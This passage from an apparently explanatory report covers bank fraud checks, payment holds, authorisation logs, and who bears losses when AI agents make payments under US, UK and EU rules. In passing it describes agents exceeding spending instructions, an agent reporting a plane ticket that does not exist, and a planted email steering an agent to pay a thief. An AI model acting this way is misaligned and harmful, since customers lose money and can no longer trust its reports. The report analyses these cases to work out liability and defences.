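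Complaints reveal some false rejections, but most people who fail a check just call again or give up. The bank can also count callers who failed a check and later proved to be genuine, and keep a separate count for people who use a speech device.

Unusually fast and unusually slow checks can both be signs of a problem. If callbacks usually take three minutes and one team's take 40 seconds, that team has probably dropped the questions about the reason for the payment. A customer who approves payments in the app within a second of the screen appearing isn't reading it. The slowest 5% of checks are also worth reviewing, since older and disabled customers are likely to be among them and an average would hide their difficulties.

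### Holds, alerts and reversal

Some frauds will get past every check, and the bank then has to notice them in time. A hold delays a risky payment so that somebody can object. In the earlier example of large transfers, fraud costs an average of $200 per request. If a one-day hold stops a third of those frauds, it saves about $67 per request, so it is worthwhile unless the delay costs a typical honest customer more. Somebody buying a house may well lose more, so customers need a way to arrange large payments in advance. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

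A hold works only if it gives someone with doubts time to act. The Arup employee would have confirmed every payment, so the alert should also reach someone outside the conversation, such as a second director or a trusted relative the customer named beforehand. The alert should go through a channel the agent can't control, because an agent that tidies the customer's inbox may archive the bank's warning along with the ads.

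The bank can cancel a payment that is still on hold and dispute a card payment through the card network, but it usually has to ask the receiving bank to return a completed wire or instant transfer. Thieves move money on quickly, so the bank should measure the time between the first alert and that request. To reverse a fraudulent change of phone number, the bank has to restore the old number and review everything confirmed through the new one.

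All of this relies on a log that shows who or what authorised each action. For the £95 payment to the plumber in the household example, the entry might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who sent the request | Household agent, signing with its own key |
| Permission used | Mandate of 2 November, second version |
| Request as received | Pay £95 to an account ending 2208 |
| Checks | Payee not on the list, so ask; monthly total £456 of £600, so pass |
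| Who approved | Account holder, by fingerprint, on the phone registered in March |
| What she saw | The exact text of the approval screen |
| Decision | Paid at 18:42 by rule, with no member of staff involved |

For a telephone call, the log entry would also include the detector's score, its threshold and software version, the clerk's opinion and the result of the callback. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that any change to an old entry can be detected. The US, the UK and the EU all require the institution to show that a customer authorised a disputed payment, and a record that the correct password was entered is weak proof when an agent may have typed it.

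### Who pays under US rules

Regulation E, the rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers can lose to *unauthorised* electronic transfers. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits that apply when somebody loses a card or code:

- up to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two business days of learning of it;
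- up to $500 if she reports it later;
- no limit on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, until she reports it.

In one of Benton's examples, a customer learns on Monday that a thief has her debit card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She can owe $500. If she had called on Wednesday, the bank would have frozen the account and she would have owed $50. A prompt alert can therefore save money for both her and the bank.

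The limits do little to help a customer who gave an agent her password. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) that the law presumes the agent's payments are authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. She bears the loss unless she had told the bank that the agent could no longer act, or the bank breached its own security procedures.

Goodwin calls this question largely settled, while the Consumer Bankers Association finds that the 1978 act has "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. They are probably thinking of different cases. The old rule about lending someone your card fits well if the agent has the password, but badly if the customer signed a mandate for £120 and the bank released £1,200, because she never gave the agent the means to spend that much.

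Liability is even harder to settle when someone hijacks the agent. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the text of the rule published by the US consumer finance regulator, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without authority. A person means a human or an organisation, so software is not a person. If a planted email makes an agent pay a thief, the bank can argue that the customer's own tool made the payment, and the customer can argue that the thief initiated it. The rule treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief tricked the customer into giving up the password, but here the thief never had it.

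Customers might instead call the payment an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unintentionally end up covering the cost of agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. The customers' argument looks weak when the bank did exactly what the agent requested.

Banks have begun to set out in their terms who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force since 24 November, says the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, and may block such tools. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi added a caution about outside agents to its agreement. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (2026) sums up the message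 in its headline as "they're on their own".

These clauses resemble older ones about human delegates. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats everything a customer's appointed delegate does as authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend". But a human delegate gets a separate username, and the customer can limit the delegate to viewing. An agent with the customer's password has no separate username or view-only limit.

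Benton notes that a bank's agreement can't make customers liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than federal regulation allows, and that a customer's carelessness doesn't raise that limit. Clauses that shift losses to customers therefore matter only where the law leaves open whether a payment was authorised. According to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), California was examining in December 2026 whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents. The log can also count against a bank, because a bank has notice of a problem once it knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorised transfer. A customer's lawyer would therefore ask about every flag that the bank recorded and ignored.

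The payment method also matters, because credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for dispute, as a panel covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted. Federal credit card rules let a customer contest goods that didn't arrive as agreed, while the debit rules cover the transfer itself, though card networks add their own protections. Neither kind of card helps in the case that American Banker's editor put to her panel, in which an agent reports buying a plane ticket that doesn't exist. If the agent paid nothing, the traveller has no payment to dispute and can only turn to the agent's maker, whose terms may exclude the claim, as Robinhood's do.

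### The UK and the EU

British and EU law gives customers stronger protection by default. If a customer did not consent to a payment, her bank must normally refund it, less at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the main issue is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave. Banks may also argue that sharing a password with an agent was gross negligence. If that argument succeeded, the customer would bear the whole loss.

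| What happened | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and pays himself | Mostly the bank | Mostly the bank | Mostly the bank |
| The agent has the password and exceeds its instructions | The customer | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A planted message makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A thief persuades the customer to pay him | Usually the customer | Usually the banks, up to £85,000 for domestic bank transfers | Usually the customer |

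The UK entry in the last row comes from a reimbursement scheme that began in October 2024. It covers people deceived by criminals, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Its drafters had no reason to consider whether it also covers someone whose agent was deceived without their knowledge.

The UK government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and The Payments Association expected a response by the end of the year (*Agentic commerce in UK retail*). The Financial Conduct Authority had already signalled in March that it might change its payment rules for agents, according to Payment Expert (2026). The law firm Ashfords notes in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that a government plan lists the legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption. American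 Express already offers protection for purchases that agents make.

In the EU, replacement payment rules would make technical providers liable, up to the value of each payment, if they fail to support strong authentication, according to the legal blog The Fine Print (2026). This could apply to a company that runs an agent's approval screen, but not to one whose agent merely misunderstood its instructions. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, describes a proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November and not yet law, that would cover contracts made by AI agents and require settings that let consumers control the agents.

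### Who should pay

At the panel PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider can improve the agent, and the customer can't inspect it. But a provider can't tell what a customer meant by an ambiguous instruction, and if it had to insure every payment, it would charge for the insurance or refuse to handle large payments. Albu reports that US officials think the law may need clarifying, and Chris Ward of Truist expects "a new set of accidents" to lead to new rules.

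It seems fairest for whoever could most easily have prevented a loss to bear it. A bank that pays more than a signed mandate allows should bear the excess, because it could have checked the payment against the mandate. A provider should pay when its agent misreports what it is buying or follows instructions in a stranger's email. The customer should bear losses from purchases that meet conditions she read and signed. The ticket to Birmingham, Alabama, would therefore be her loss if the approval screen showed the state, and the provider's if it showed only "Birmingham".
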